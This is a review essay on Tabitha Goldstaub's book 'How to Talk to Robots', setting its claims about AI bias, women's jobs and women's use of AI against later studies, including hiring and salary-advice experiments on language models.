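# Tabitha Goldstaub's book "How to Talk to Robots" (2020): its arguments and its reception

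## What is the book, and whose expertise does it draw on?

Tabitha Goldstaub's *How To Talk To Robots: A Girls' Guide To a Future Dominated by AI* introduces artificial intelligence (AI) to women with no technical background. Fourth Estate, an imprint of HarperCollins, published the 256-page hardback on 29 October 2020. Goldstaub explains what AI is, where it came from, and its risks and rewards, then devotes a long stretch of the book to interviews with women whose work touches on the technology. The book came out two years before ChatGPT made large language models (systems that learn from very large amounts of text and can converse, write and code) familiar to the public, and its examples are mostly photo filters, recommendation feeds, maps and voice assistants.

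Goldstaub is an entrepreneur rather than an engineer, and told Charlotte Metcalf in *Conversations at Scarfes Bar* that she was "far too dyslexic to learn coding". She co-founded CognitionX, a company that connects clients with experts on AI, and the CogX festival, which grew from small dinners into an event for more than 100,000 people in person and online, according to Brummell's *Future force* (2021). When the book appeared, she chaired the UK AI Council, an independent committee that advised the government on AI. In Secret Leaders' *Tabitha Goldstaub*, a podcast episode about her career, she said the government could have chosen from "so many better experts", but nobody "who could be the glue to hold them together". She plays a similar role in the book, putting a beginner's questions to specialists and passing on their answers.

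### Origin and editions

The book began with a talk Goldstaub gave to a group of creative women at *Riposte* magazine about her fear of what AI would do to women's jobs. She told Metcalf that she became "quite tearful" when she saw that none of them knew what was coming. Michelle Kane, the publicity director at HarperCollins, was in the audience and approached her afterwards. Goldstaub had never thought of writing a book, but she liked the idea of a handbook that women could carry in their bags, and she liked it more when the publisher suggested that the fashion chain Topshop might sell it.

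The title did not mention women at first, or at least not in every version. The bookseller Adlibris still lists the book as *How To Talk To Robots and Why You Should* (2020), with the subtitle *A Beginner's Handbook to Successfully Navigating a Future Dominated by Artificial Intelligence*, a date of 1 July 2020 and 192 pages. The finished hardback has 256 pages, but page counts in advance listings are often guesses, so the difference may mean little. One chapter must have been added late, because it is about the coronavirus. The audiobook, read by Imogen Wilde and a little over six and a half hours long, came out on the same day as the hardback, and a paperback was on sale by December 2021.

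Goldstaub donates proceeds from the book to Rosa, a charity that funds grassroots women's organisations in the UK, but it is unclear how much. On the book's website, in *Support Rosa* (2020), she writes of "donating proceeds from this book" without specifying a share. Nadja Sayej (2021), in *6 Key Takeaways From the Book That Empowers Women in AI*, says only that it is "a portion".

### The nine chapters

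Perlego, an online library, displays the first chapter, the opening of the second and the table of contents. For the rest of the book, this report relies on quotations and descriptions from people who read it, chiefly Sayej and reviewers on the website Goodreads.

A foreword and a glossary come before the numbered chapters. According to Sayej, the glossary has entries for "filter bubble" (the narrow range of material people see when software selects it based on their past behaviour), "neural networks" (programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units) and "gender data gap" (the shortage of data about women, which leaves systems built on the available data fitted to men).

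Chapter 1, "What is AI?", starts with things the reader already uses, such as spam filters and Google Maps, and ends with an interview in which a journalist defines the basic terms. "A Potted History of AI" follows. Chapter 3, "How Does AI Work?", most likely introduces the terms that reviewers remember: algorithms, the sets of steps a computer follows to turn an input into a result, and training data, the examples from which a machine-learning system learns its behaviour. One reviewer quotes Goldstaub on why companies collect so much of this data. "It's not your individual data that is powerful", she writes. She explains that the power comes from combining it with other people's, so that the system learns about people like you.

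Chapters 4 and 5 are titled "How Not to Talk to Robots: The Potential Risks" and "Why Talk to Robots: The Potential Rewards". The risks reviewers report are biased training data, military misuse, and the question of who is responsible for what a driverless car does. As rewards, Goldstaub imagines software that marks tests so that teachers can plan lessons, and she describes rAInbow, a chatbot that the technologist Kriti Sharma's group developed for people in abusive relationships in South Africa.

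Chapter 6, "AI and the Coronavirus Crisis", uses examples from the pandemic. BlueDot, a Canadian company, detected the outbreak early with software that reviews news reports, airline ticket data and other sources, and hospitals could use image-reading algorithms to look for pneumonia in X-rays. Goldstaub also asks whether the pandemic hurt women more than men because women do most care work, which has little to do with AI. Chapter 7, "The Interviews", is long, and several readers thought it would work better as a podcast. The book ends with "Actions" and "What Next?". According to one reviewer, "What Next?" contains the large list of books, podcasts and courses.

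Judging by their titles, only chapters 1 and 3 are mainly about how the technology works. This fits Goldstaub's purpose, since she wants readers to feel comfortable with AI and to have a say in it. She tells them in the first chapter that they do not need to become coders or statisticians.

### The terms, as Karen Hao explains them

Goldstaub takes her definition of AI from Karen Hao, a journalist and engineer whose articles in *MIT Technology Review* she had used to learn about the subject. Hao tells her that AI, broadly, is a field that tries to recreate human intelligence in machines. People get confused because they use the same word for the field's ambition, artificial general intelligence (AGI), and for its products. AGI could learn, reason and act across tasks as people do, and Hao likens it to Janet, the highly intelligent helper in the television comedy *The Good Place*. The products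 of 2020 were all narrow AI, which performs specific tasks such as adding dog ears to a Snapchat photo, ranking posts on Facebook or choosing songs on Spotify. Hao warns that people who confuse the two think AI is far more advanced than it is.

Hao adds that the definition of AI keeps changing. Much of what counted as AI thirty years earlier no longer did, and experts were arguing fiercely over whether AGI was possible. The division into narrow AI and AGI was a good one for a beginner in 2020, but it is harder to apply to a large language model, which can translate, tutor and write code without being built for any one of those jobs.

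She also separates AI from robots, a useful distinction because the "robots" she wants women to talk to are mostly algorithms on a phone. She describes AI as software and robotics as hardware, like the brain and the body. Most AI has no body and runs unseen inside a website or an app. Many robots have no AI. A factory machine that follows hard-coded rules, for example, cannot learn or adapt when something unexpected happens. A self-driving car combines the two. Roboticists would object that they also write a great deal of software, but the comparison still makes the basic distinction clear.

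Goldstaub asks Hao what happens if people rely on AI too much. Hao answers that companies that need profits make the most popular products, so their algorithms push users to stay a little longer and become good at finding the weaknesses that make people spend. Her one piece of advice is "Command algorithms; don't let them command you!" She suggests using these products deliberately, for example by switching off Facebook's automatic photo-tagging or watching some radically different videos on YouTube to reteach its algorithm.

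If this works at all, it works only where the user's own clicks feed the algorithm. A woman whose bank uses AI to decide on her loan can't influence the decision that way, and Goldstaub lists loan decisions among the uses of AI a few pages earlier.

### The history chapter

Goldstaub arranges chapter 2 as a timeline of individuals, but she warns at the start that innovation never runs in such a straight line, and that new ideas come from many people working together. She writes that historians of computing have too often presented "a series of geniuses", all of them men, and left out women, particularly women of colour. Her main explanation is that the people who wrote history were the people who held power, white men. Patricia Fara, a historian of science at Cambridge, gave her the principle: "Broadening what counts as science's history entails recognising and crediting women's involvement."

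Goldstaub searched for all the women who had a part in developing AI, but found that many had never been recorded in the archives. Her history is therefore "potted", made up of the stories that inspired her most. As a timeline of remarkable women, it keeps something of the pattern she complains about, though with different names.

The ENIAC programmers suit her argument better because they were a team. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built this early electronic computer to calculate artillery tables for the US Army, and they showed it to the public in 1946. Its first programmers were six women. Goldstaub writes about Jean Bartik and Betty Snyder, who with their colleagues had to teach themselves to operate the machine because the engineers had no time for manuals or classes. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* names two more of the group, Marlyn Wescoff and Ruth Lichterman,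 and confirms that the women received little credit. Bartik told an audience in 2008 that the ENIAC was not working the day before its first demonstration. LAist reports that her team stayed late into the night and fixed it, and that nobody then invited them to the dinner. The press ran pictures of the women without their names.

In a passage that Sayej quotes, Goldstaub calls the ENIAC a "150-foot-tall machine", but it stood about eight feet high. The figure may be a garbled length, since the cabinets would have stretched roughly a hundred feet if laid end to end. Sayej describes the ENIAC as the first electronic, programmable digital computer, but it was only the first *general-purpose* one. British codebreakers were already using the electronic Colossus in 1944.

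Grace Hopper, another of the chapter's subjects, had a doctorate in mathematics and was one of the first programmers of the Harvard Mark I in the 1940s. After the war, she and Bartik both worked on the UNIVAC, an early commercial computer. Sayej rightly credits her with helping to develop the programming language COBOL. A committee designed it in 1959, borrowing heavily from Hopper's earlier language FLOW-MATIC, in which programmers wrote commands in English words.

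Goldstaub's hero is Dorothy Vaughan, a mathematician at the American agency that became NASA. Vaughan led a segregated unit of Black women who did calculations by hand. When electronic computers arrived, she learned to program them and taught her staff to do the same. Goldstaub offers her as a model for women now facing AI.

Fourth Estate promises readers the stories of unsung heroines "since the rise of AI in the 1960s". Vaughan, Hopper and the ENIAC team started two decades earlier, in computing rather than AI. Goldstaub has a fair reason to include them, since much of AI's history grew out of early computers, but their stories are better evidence of who got credit for programming than of who shaped AI.

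### The interviewees

The publisher's description names four of the women in the interview chapter: Martha Lane Fox, Hannah Fry, Jeanette Winterson and Sharmadean Reid. Singler, writing on her own website before publication, adds herself and Jess Wade, and says Wade drew the portraits of all the interviewees. Hao is a seventh, and there are probably others.

| Interviewee | Field | Connection with AI |
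| --- | --- | --- |
| Karen Hao | Journalism | Reported on AI for *MIT Technology Review* |
| Martha Lane Fox | Business | Co-founded the travel site Lastminute.com; chaired the board of the file-sharing company WeTransfer |
| Hannah Fry | Mathematics and broadcasting | Models human behaviour; wrote *Hello World*, a book on algorithms |
| Jeanette Winterson | Fiction and essays | Writes about AI and the future of humanity |
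| Sharmadean Reid | Business | Founded Beautystack, a booking platform for beauty treatments |
| Beth Singler | Anthropology | Studies how people imagine AI, often in religious terms |
| Jess Wade | Physics | Researches materials at Imperial College London |

None of the seven builds AI systems for a living. Fry, who works with mathematical models, comes closest. Hao and Singler study AI or report on it, and Lane Fox and Reid know technology from running companies. Winterson later published *12 Bytes*, twelve essays on AI, which she discusses in the London Review of Books' bookshop event *Jeanette Winterson and Victoria Turk*. Wade's campaign to get overlooked people recognised connects her to the book more than her physics does. By December 2023 she had created or edited 1,923 Wikipedia pages to add more women and people of colour, according to AIhub's *The Good Robot Podcast* (2023).

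The selection of interviewees follows from Goldstaub's claim in chapter 1 that companies making AI will need linguists, historians, philosophers and designers as well as engineers. Women who run or develop AI projects appear elsewhere in the book as examples, including Kriti Sharma and Joanna Shields, the chief executive of the drug-discovery company BenevolentAI. But the known interviewees don't include the people who collect training data, test systems on different groups of people and decide when a system is good enough to release. Bias enters or is caught at those stages.

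Six of the seven are British, and Hao is American. Reid already knew Goldstaub, having founded Future Girl Corp with her in 2016 to support women who lead businesses. Bayes Centre's *The Turing Lectures* (2021) lists the organisation among Goldstaub's credentials. Goldstaub acknowledges "my position as a privileged woman living and working in London". But she addresses chapter 1 to nurses, hospital porters, shop workers and people in the gig economy, and none of the seven does a job of that kind.

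## Why does the book say women should engage with AI, and is it right about bias?

Goldstaub makes her case in chapter 1. She first argues that readers can't realistically ignore AI, because they already use it every day and will encounter it at work too.

AI systems can pick up people's prejudices from their training data. Goldstaub asks what would happen if machines treated existing pay gaps, or the idea that a woman belongs at home, as normal. She fears that a century of progress for women "could very easily be wiped out".

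Goldstaub then turns to the people who build AI, citing what she calls a widely publicised figure: only 13 per cent of engineers and data scientists in the West are women. She hopes some readers will go on to change that. She asks readers to use AI, to feel comfortable working beside it, and to have a say in how companies build and deploy it, but she doesn't ask most of them to learn to code. She writes that "AI should be democratised not professionalised", meaning that the power should not stay with a few people, most of them men.

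Goldstaub's advice to learn to use AI depends only on the first step of her argument. Her advice to help shape it depends on her claims about bias and about who builds AI, which she tends to treat as one. She told Metcalf, "Tech teams are largely white males, so the data is skewed towards men." But engineers rarely produce the data. A firm's hiring records come from years of decisions by its managers, and a team of women engineers would start from the same skewed records as a team of men.

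### How bias gets into a hiring model

Suppose a firm had 1,000 equally qualified applicants, 800 men and 200 women, and its managers hired 160 of the men (20 per cent) and 20 of the women (10 per cent). An engineer deletes the names and the gender field from all 1,000 CVs, then trains a model on them to predict whom the managers would hire. But some of the CVs mention a women's hockey team, and the managers hired only one in ten of those applicants, compared with nearly one in five of everyone else. The model therefore gives a lower score to any CV that mentions the team. Nobody wrote a rule about women, and the model works well by the usual measure, because it correctly predicts what the managers did.

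The harm in this example comes from the gap between the hiring rates of 20 and 10 per cent. If the managers had hired 20 per cent of each group, men would still outnumber women among the hires by four to one, but being on the hockey team would no longer predict rejection. A cruder model that scores CVs only by their resemblance to those of past hires would still mark the hockey player down.

Something similar happened at Amazon, where a team had been building programs since 2014 to give job applicants between one and five stars, as Dastin (2018) reported in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. The programs learned from ten years of CVs sent to the company, mostly by men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). They gave lower ratings to CVs containing the word "women's" and to graduates of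 certain women's colleges, as Goodman explains in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*. Amazon edited the software to treat such terms as neutral. By early 2017 it had given up on the tool because it couldn't be sure the software wouldn't find other ways to discriminate, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. Likewise, if an engineer at the invented firm removed the hockey team, the model might rely on career breaks instead.

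So Goldstaub was right about the mechanism in 2020. But the large language models that employers and applicants use now do not depend on one firm's records, and their developers train them further to give answers the developers approve of.

### Are current models biased against women?

In most of the recent hiring tests, however, AI models favoured women. For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) invented pairs of candidates for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs in the United States. Each pair had the same education and work history, but one candidate had a man's name and the other a woman's. The researchers told 13 models to act as hiring managers and decide, one candidate at a time, whether to offer a phone interview. Each model judged 48,048 pairs. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, chose men 1.92 percentage points more often. Ten of the twelve later models favoured women,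 by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and the other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no measurable gap.

Gao and colleagues suspect that the developers' further training caused the reversal, and they point out that favouring women is also unfair. Their comparison over time is weak because only one of the models dates from 2023. But other researchers have also found a preference for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, cites Rozado's test of 22 models across 70 professions, in which nearly all the models favoured women.

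The main evidence against this comes from India. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) took 332,044 job adverts from a government website and asked several mid-sized open models to choose between an equally qualified "Mr. X" and "Ms. X". Most leaned towards men, especially for better-paid jobs, but the share of choices that went to the woman ranged from 1.4 per cent for Ministral to 87.3 per cent for Gemma. The forced choice probably exaggerates these differences, because the candidates differ only in gender and a model with a slight leaning can pick the same one almost every time. In the American test, both could get an interview.

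Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi then adjusted each model so that it picked women for half the jobs. Most models still tended to pick women for the lower-paid half. With Ministral, the advertised pay for jobs that went to women was less than half that for jobs that went to men.

The larger commercial models also do badly on pay. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent four models 80,000 requests for negotiation advice on behalf of invented job candidates. The candidates had the same qualifications and experience, and only their first names and pronouns revealed their gender. All four models suggested lower salaries to women. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest average gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the narrowest, at $1,594.

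The models also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation help higher for men, although no request mentioned children or family. Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each item with a breadwinner or a caregiver, and the models' rankings closely followed those associations (a correlation of −0.71, where −1 would be a perfect match). In an earlier round of 6,000 open-ended requests, four-fifths of mentions of childcare support appeared in advice to women.

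This is close to what Goldstaub feared in chapter 1 about pay gaps and a woman's place in the home. Gao and colleagues' hiring test included three of the same four models. In that test, Llama 3.3 70B favoured women, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini treated the sexes alike, yet all three advised women to ask for less money. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found much the same pattern in older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Across all the models tested, women were 14.46 per cent more likely to get the job than men with identical CVs, but most of the models offered them lower pay.

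An employer who tested GPT-5.4-mini only on hiring would have concluded that it had no gender bias. In *Patterns of Inclusion*, Kelan examines how people come to see algorithmic bias as "ultimately fixable", and these results give some reason to doubt that it is. Developers seem to have removed the old bias from hiring decisions, often overcorrecting, but left it in salary advice.

The pay study by Born and colleagues is limited because it used only typically white names and measured what the models advised rather than what anyone then asked for or earned. Companies have since released newer models. Still, Goldstaub's general warning that AI can repeat old stereotypes holds up better than the familiar example of a machine that rejects women's CVs.

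### Do more diverse builders make fairer systems?

In her *Independent* article *I work in AI*, Goldstaub (2021) again links biased technology to a male-dominated industry. Many people share this view. The World Economic Forum (2021) calls diverse teams "one of the more effective ways to address bias in AI".

In the best test, from the same year as the book, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020, *Biased Programmers?*) asked about 400 machine-learning engineers, 29 per cent of them women, to write an algorithm that predicts people's maths test scores from the sort of facts that appear on a job application. One group worked with data that left some kinds of people out, as real data often do, and another with a representative sample. Two more groups got the flawed data with either a reminder that algorithms can be biased, or that reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting the problem.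 The researchers knew the true scores of the 20,000 people whose results the engineers had to predict. They could also change only a person's gender in the data and see whether the prediction changed.

Most of the bias came from the data. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or engineers from minorities wrote less biased code than other engineers. Engineers with better data also put in more effort, which accounted for a third of the improvement. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased.

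One result does favour mixed teams. Two men's algorithms tended to make the same mistakes, so averaging their predictions left many of those mistakes in place, while the mistakes of a man's and a woman's algorithms partly cancelled out. If two algorithms have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has a variance of σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging therefore removes half the variance when the errors are uncorrelated, but only a tenth when their correlation is 0.8. This improves accuracy, but a more accurate system can still treat women worse than men.

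The experiment leaves part of Goldstaub's claim untested. Cowgill and colleagues gave the engineers their data and told them what to predict. In a company, somebody has to choose both and decide whether the product is good enough to release. Goldstaub is talking about decisions like these when she complains, in a passage Sayej quotes, of "rooms mainly filled with white men", and she says the problem is a lack of varied experience.

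Newer studies come closer to showing how a team's makeup affects its decisions, but their evidence is weak. In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) asked 27 pairs of software students to rank proposed features for an AI system that would assess loans. Eight of the features risked discrimination. Pairs with at least one LGBTQ member firmly rejected an average of 5.23 of the eight, compared with 4.29 for the other pairs. But the other pairs gave top priority to more of the features that promoted fairness (2.21 against 1.69), and the sample was too small for tests of statistical significance. The study also concerns sexual orientation, so it provides little evidence about the effect of adding women to a team.

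For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (2026), De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes interviewed 25 people from four AI teams at a company in Brazil and Portugal. The staff said that working with different kinds of people helped them notice bias. They may well be right, but the researchers relied on the staff's impressions and did not measure whether the finished systems were fairer.

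On this evidence, a company that wants a less biased product should examine its data before the makeup of its engineering team. The money and influence that AI jobs bring are other reasons to want more women in the field.

### How many women work in AI?

Estimates of women's share of AI jobs depend on which jobs are counted. Goldstaub's 13 per cent covers engineers and data scientists in the West. The World Economic Forum's figure from the same year is twice as high, but it covers all data and AI positions. Most of the newer numbers come from LinkedIn, whose findings appear in Carrier Management (2026), Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) and a compilation by WomenTech Network.

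| Women's share | Group | Place and date | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13% | Engineers and data scientists | "The West", book of 2020 | Goldstaub |
| 26% | Data and AI positions | Report of 2020 | World Economic Forum |
| 34.3% | AI professionals on LinkedIn | United States, 2025 | WomenTech Network |
| 27% | AI roles at AI companies | 27 countries, report of 2026 | Carrier Management |
| 13% | Executives at AI companies | 27 countries, report of 2026 | Carrier Management |
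| 26% | New hires into AI roles | United States, 2025 | Axios |
| 18% | New hires as "member of technical staff" | United States, 2025 | Axios |

These figures do not show a doubling since 2020. The share of women among AI engineers and developers in Europe is falling, according to interface's *Talent in talent out*. In other American occupations, women made up half of new hires in 2025.

Pay follows the same pattern. A "member of technical staff", who typically does research and engineering at an AI lab, has a median advertised salary of $223,000, according to Axios. For data annotators, who label the examples that models learn from, the figure is $51,000, and about half of them are women. Many women therefore already help to make AI, but not in the roles that Goldstaub has in mind.

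### Decisions that a woman cannot influence alone

Learning to use AI gives a woman no control over the software an employer uses to screen applicants, and she may not know that the software exists. She also couldn't tell from her own rejection that it was biased. If an employer had screened applicants with GPT-3.5-turbo, and it behaved as it did in the hiring test, then for every hundred women and hundred men with the same CVs, about two fewer women would have got an interview.

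As part of her answer, Goldstaub encourages grassroots groups to join forces, and Sayej quotes her telling readers that a voice is "much louder" when it represents more people. She also points to the law, telling Metcalf that people have "a legal right to an explanation" and a right to know how much data platforms such as Facebook hold on them. British law lets people ask for their data, but lawyers have long disputed how much a company must explain about a particular decision. Even with a full explanation, a woman might not know whether a man would have got the loan.

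To find that out, someone has to compare a large number of decisions. An individual can't do that, but groups can, and laws can require it. Gao and colleagues describe a case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for many large employers. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the company must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and the European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk.

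Goldstaub also wants a wider range of people involved when companies make these decisions. The experiments do not show that this makes systems fairer, but someone involved can at least demand an audit before launch, which an applicant cannot.

Her advice to individuals works better when a woman is using the system herself. A woman who asks a chatbot what salary to request can ask again under a man's name and see whether the figure goes up, repeating the comparison a few times because the answers vary. She has to know this is worth trying, and an introductory book is a good place to tell her.

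### The promised rewards

The book also gives hopeful reasons to take an interest in AI. Sayej mentions software that takes paperwork off doctors and nurses, an app that describes the surroundings to people with poor sight, and Kheiron Medical, whose AI works alongside radiologists to find breast cancer faster. Breast screening was a good example to choose, given the results of a Swedish trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening in which AI helped decide whether a scan needed one reader or two and helped the readers spot cancers. Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, and gave no more false alarms. Cancers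 found between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but that difference could be due to chance. Radiologists also had 44.2 per cent less reading to do, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The women in the trial did not have to learn anything about AI to benefit, because doctors and researchers had chosen and tested the system for them.

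## What does the book say about jobs, and what has happened since?

In chapter 1, Goldstaub describes two possible futures for work. In one, AI takes over boring, repetitive tasks, and people spend the time saved on creative projects and on each other. In the other, which she calls "much scarier", AI widens the poverty gap and makes life worse for many people, especially the most vulnerable.

The same software could lead to shorter hours or to job losses. Suppose ten secretaries each save a fifth of their time by using AI. They could all move to a four-day week on the same pay, or their employer could keep eight of them and dismiss two. Goldstaub concentrates on what workers can do for themselves. She doesn't want women to be more at risk of losing their jobs "because there wasn't enough material out there" to prepare them for using AI. She assumes that AI threatens women's jobs in particular,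 and that women who learn to use it will be safer. The evidence is much stronger for the first assumption than for the second.

### The figure of 1.5 million

Brummell traces the book to 2018, when statistics supposedly showed that 1.5 million people in England were at risk of losing their jobs to AI, 70 per cent of them women. The figures match those in an article the Office for National Statistics (ONS) published on 25 March 2019, so either the interviewer got the year wrong or some other figure prompted Goldstaub's talk at *Riposte*.

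The ONS also made a milder claim. It estimated that 1.5 million jobs were at high risk of having "some of their duties and tasks" automated, not that the people doing them would lose their jobs. It counted any technology that replaces human work, whether or not it involves AI, and gave the supermarket self-checkout as an example.

To get the figure, the ONS analysed about 20 million jobs in England in 2017. It looked at the tasks in each occupation and estimated the probability that technology could replace some of them. It called an occupation high-risk if the probability was above 70 per cent, and 7.4 per cent of the jobs were in such occupations. The total depends on that cut-off. Even where the automation risk is high, an employer may still prefer to keep the staff.

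Women held 70.2 per cent of the high-risk jobs, or about 1.05 million, and men held the other 0.45 million. If women held about half of the 20 million jobs, roughly one woman in ten worked in a high-risk occupation, compared with fewer than one man in twenty. Age made a bigger difference than sex. High-risk jobs employed 15.7 per cent of workers aged 20 to 24, compared with 1.3 per cent of those aged 35 to 39.

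The three occupations most at risk were waiting staff, shelf fillers and basic sales workers. Doctors, university teachers and senior staff in education were the safest.

Newspapers had reported the automation of tasks as the loss of jobs long before Brummell did. The day after the ONS published its article, Oppenheim (2019) wrote in *Women much more likely than men to lose job to robot* that 1.5 million people were at high risk of "losing their jobs to automation". Oppenheim also quoted a finding from the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, that would have suited Goldstaub's audience better. Three in four men with degrees were in low-risk jobs, compared with only six in ten women with degrees.

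That audience was creative women, whereas the ONS had found the highest risk in low-skilled, routine work. Goldstaub's fear for them looks more reasonable now than it did on the ONS figures, because generative AI can produce text, images or code on request and so do some of the work of writers and designers. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, notes that well-paid professional jobs are among the most susceptible to it, and that early studies of freelance platforms found falling demand for the kinds of work it can do.

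### Why office work became the main concern

Researchers now usually estimate an occupation's exposure to generative AI, meaning how much of the work it could do or help with. The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, published an index of exposure with a Polish research institute in May 2025. UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) lists its sources as nearly 30,000 job descriptions, surveys of workers, experts' reviews and AI models. Worldwide, 4.7 per cent of women's jobs were in the most exposed category, compared with 2.4 per cent of men's. In high-income countries, where more people work in offices, the figures were 9.6 per cent for women and 3.5 per cent for men, according to the website eTrade for all.

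Clerical jobs, which are mostly done by women, are the most exposed to language models. A secretary enters data, formats documents and arranges meetings, and these tasks consist almost entirely of handling words and records. Waitresses and shelf fillers are less exposed because a language model can't carry plates or lift boxes.

In a March 2026 brief, the ILO found that 29 per cent of occupations dominated by women were exposed to generative AI, against 16 per cent of those dominated by men. In the highest exposure categories, the figures were 16 per cent and 3 per cent. In the UK, more than 40 per cent of women's employment was exposed. The ILO's broad category includes jobs in which AI may only help with some of the tasks, so this figure is not directly comparable with the one woman in ten in the ONS data. The ILO expects the main effect to be on the quality of jobs, for example through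 heavier workloads, closer monitoring or less independence.

Exposure to AI is also a poor guide to who will suffer, because some people can change jobs more easily than others. CBS News' *AI poses bigger threat in jobs with more women, study finds* reports an estimate that about 70 per cent of exposed American workers could probably find another job with similar pay if they lost theirs. These workers tend to be in fields such as marketing, finance and science. The findings in Cerquitelli's *When AI Enters the Workplace, Who Faces Greater Risks?* (2026) suggest that exposed men are more likely than exposed women to be able to find such work. In occupations dominated by men, exposure is concentrated in skilled, well-paid work, whereas in those dominated by women it is about as high in low-paid jobs as in well-paid ones.

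Few British estimates predict job losses. A report on London estimated that 46 per cent of the city's workers are in jobs AI could partly automate, but stressed that this was not a forecast of job losses, according to GMX (2026). However, the City of London Corporation warns in a report on technology and financial services that 119,000 clerical roles, mostly held by women, could disappear over the next decade, according to Eastern Eye's *Women in tech face higher AI job risk*.

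### What has happened to women's employment?

The most detailed American figures come from the Pew Research Center's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026), which compares employment in 2017–19 with employment from January 2023 to June 2026. Pew scored 480 occupations from 0 to 3.5 according to how much of their work AI could do or help with. It estimated that men's employment had grown by 17.8 per cent and women's by 0.5 per cent in occupations with the highest score. In those with the lowest score, it estimated that men's employment had fallen by 4.9 per cent and women's had hardly changed.

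The results look worse for women without degrees. Adkins (2026), in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*, gives the difference in employment growth that went with each extra point of exposure:

| Education | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High school or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Four-year degree or more | +0.8% | +0.7% |
| All workers | +6.3% | +0.2% |

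The figures for people with four-year degrees are too small to distinguish from zero. The −9.5 per cent means that, among women who left education after high school, employment did worse in more exposed occupations, by about that much for each point on the scale. It does not mean that these women lost nearly a tenth of their jobs. Many women without degrees are secretaries, receptionists and customer service representatives. Men without degrees more often drive trucks or work in construction, so the gains in the table apply to relatively few of them.

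One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing clerical workers, but Pew did not establish the cause. Its comparison also leaves out 2020 to 2022, so any lasting effects of the pandemic are mixed with those of AI.

Other data give less reason for alarm. American women's employment has reached a record level, according to ZipRecruiter's *Record-High Women's Employment Meets the AI Stress Test*. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared industries in Europe and the United States and found no clear evidence that employment had changed more in those that used more AI. But an industry can replace receptionists with engineers without changing its total number of staff, so this result does not rule out Pew's finding.

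### Do women still use AI less than men?

Early studies found a gender gap in the use of generative AI almost everywhere. *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI*, by Otis, Cranney and colleagues, combined 18 studies of more than 140,000 people. Women were about 20 per cent less likely than men to use generative AI, according to Jackson (2025), in *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds*. Otis and colleagues reported in a 2024 version of their paper that the gap remained even when women and men had equal access to the technology.

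Among people who use ChatGPT on their own accounts, the gender gap has since closed. Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025) reports that as many as 80 per cent of users were men in the first weeks after its release. The share of users with typically feminine names rose from 37 per cent in January 2024 to 52 per cent in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that this share was still rising in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI guesses gender from first names and leaves out those it can't classify. It also leaves out employer-provided accounts, which matter most for Goldstaub's argument about jobs.

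Men are still more likely than women to use generative AI at work. Henseke used a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, in which 13.8 per cent of men and 9.7 per cent of women did so. Differences in education did not explain the gap, which widened when Henseke compared women and men with the same education and seniority. It was largest in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, where men were 7.5 percentage points more likely to use AI than women in the same occupation.

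Bick and colleagues surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries in 2025 and early 2026. Men were more likely than women to use AI in every country except Germany, by an average of 4 percentage points. The gap in Henseke's data was about the same in points, but far fewer people used AI then, so women's rate was 30 per cent below men's. In the later surveys, about a third of workers used AI, so a 4-point gap puts women's rate only a little more than a tenth below men's. The comparison is rough because the surveys covered different countries and used different questions, but it suggests that the gap at work has narrowed.

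Worry about AI may explain part of the remaining gap between women and men. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) found that British women used generative AI less when they were concerned about its effects on mental health, privacy, the environment or jobs, and that the gap was wider among people with such concerns. Women who were optimistic about AI's effect on society increased their use more. The study can't show that worry reduces women's use, since using AI may make people less worried about it. But if worry does reduce use, telling women that AI threatens their jobs could discourage some of them from trying it, and Goldstaub's chapter on the rewards may do more than her statistic to get them started.

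In Italy, older women are the furthest behind men in using generative AI. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) found that women aged 18 to 34 were 5 percentage points less likely than men of the same age to use it, but among people over 65 the gap was 17.3 points. A beginner's guide would probably be more useful to these older women than to the young readers whom Goldstaub hoped to reach through Topshop.

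### The pandemic and the time to learn

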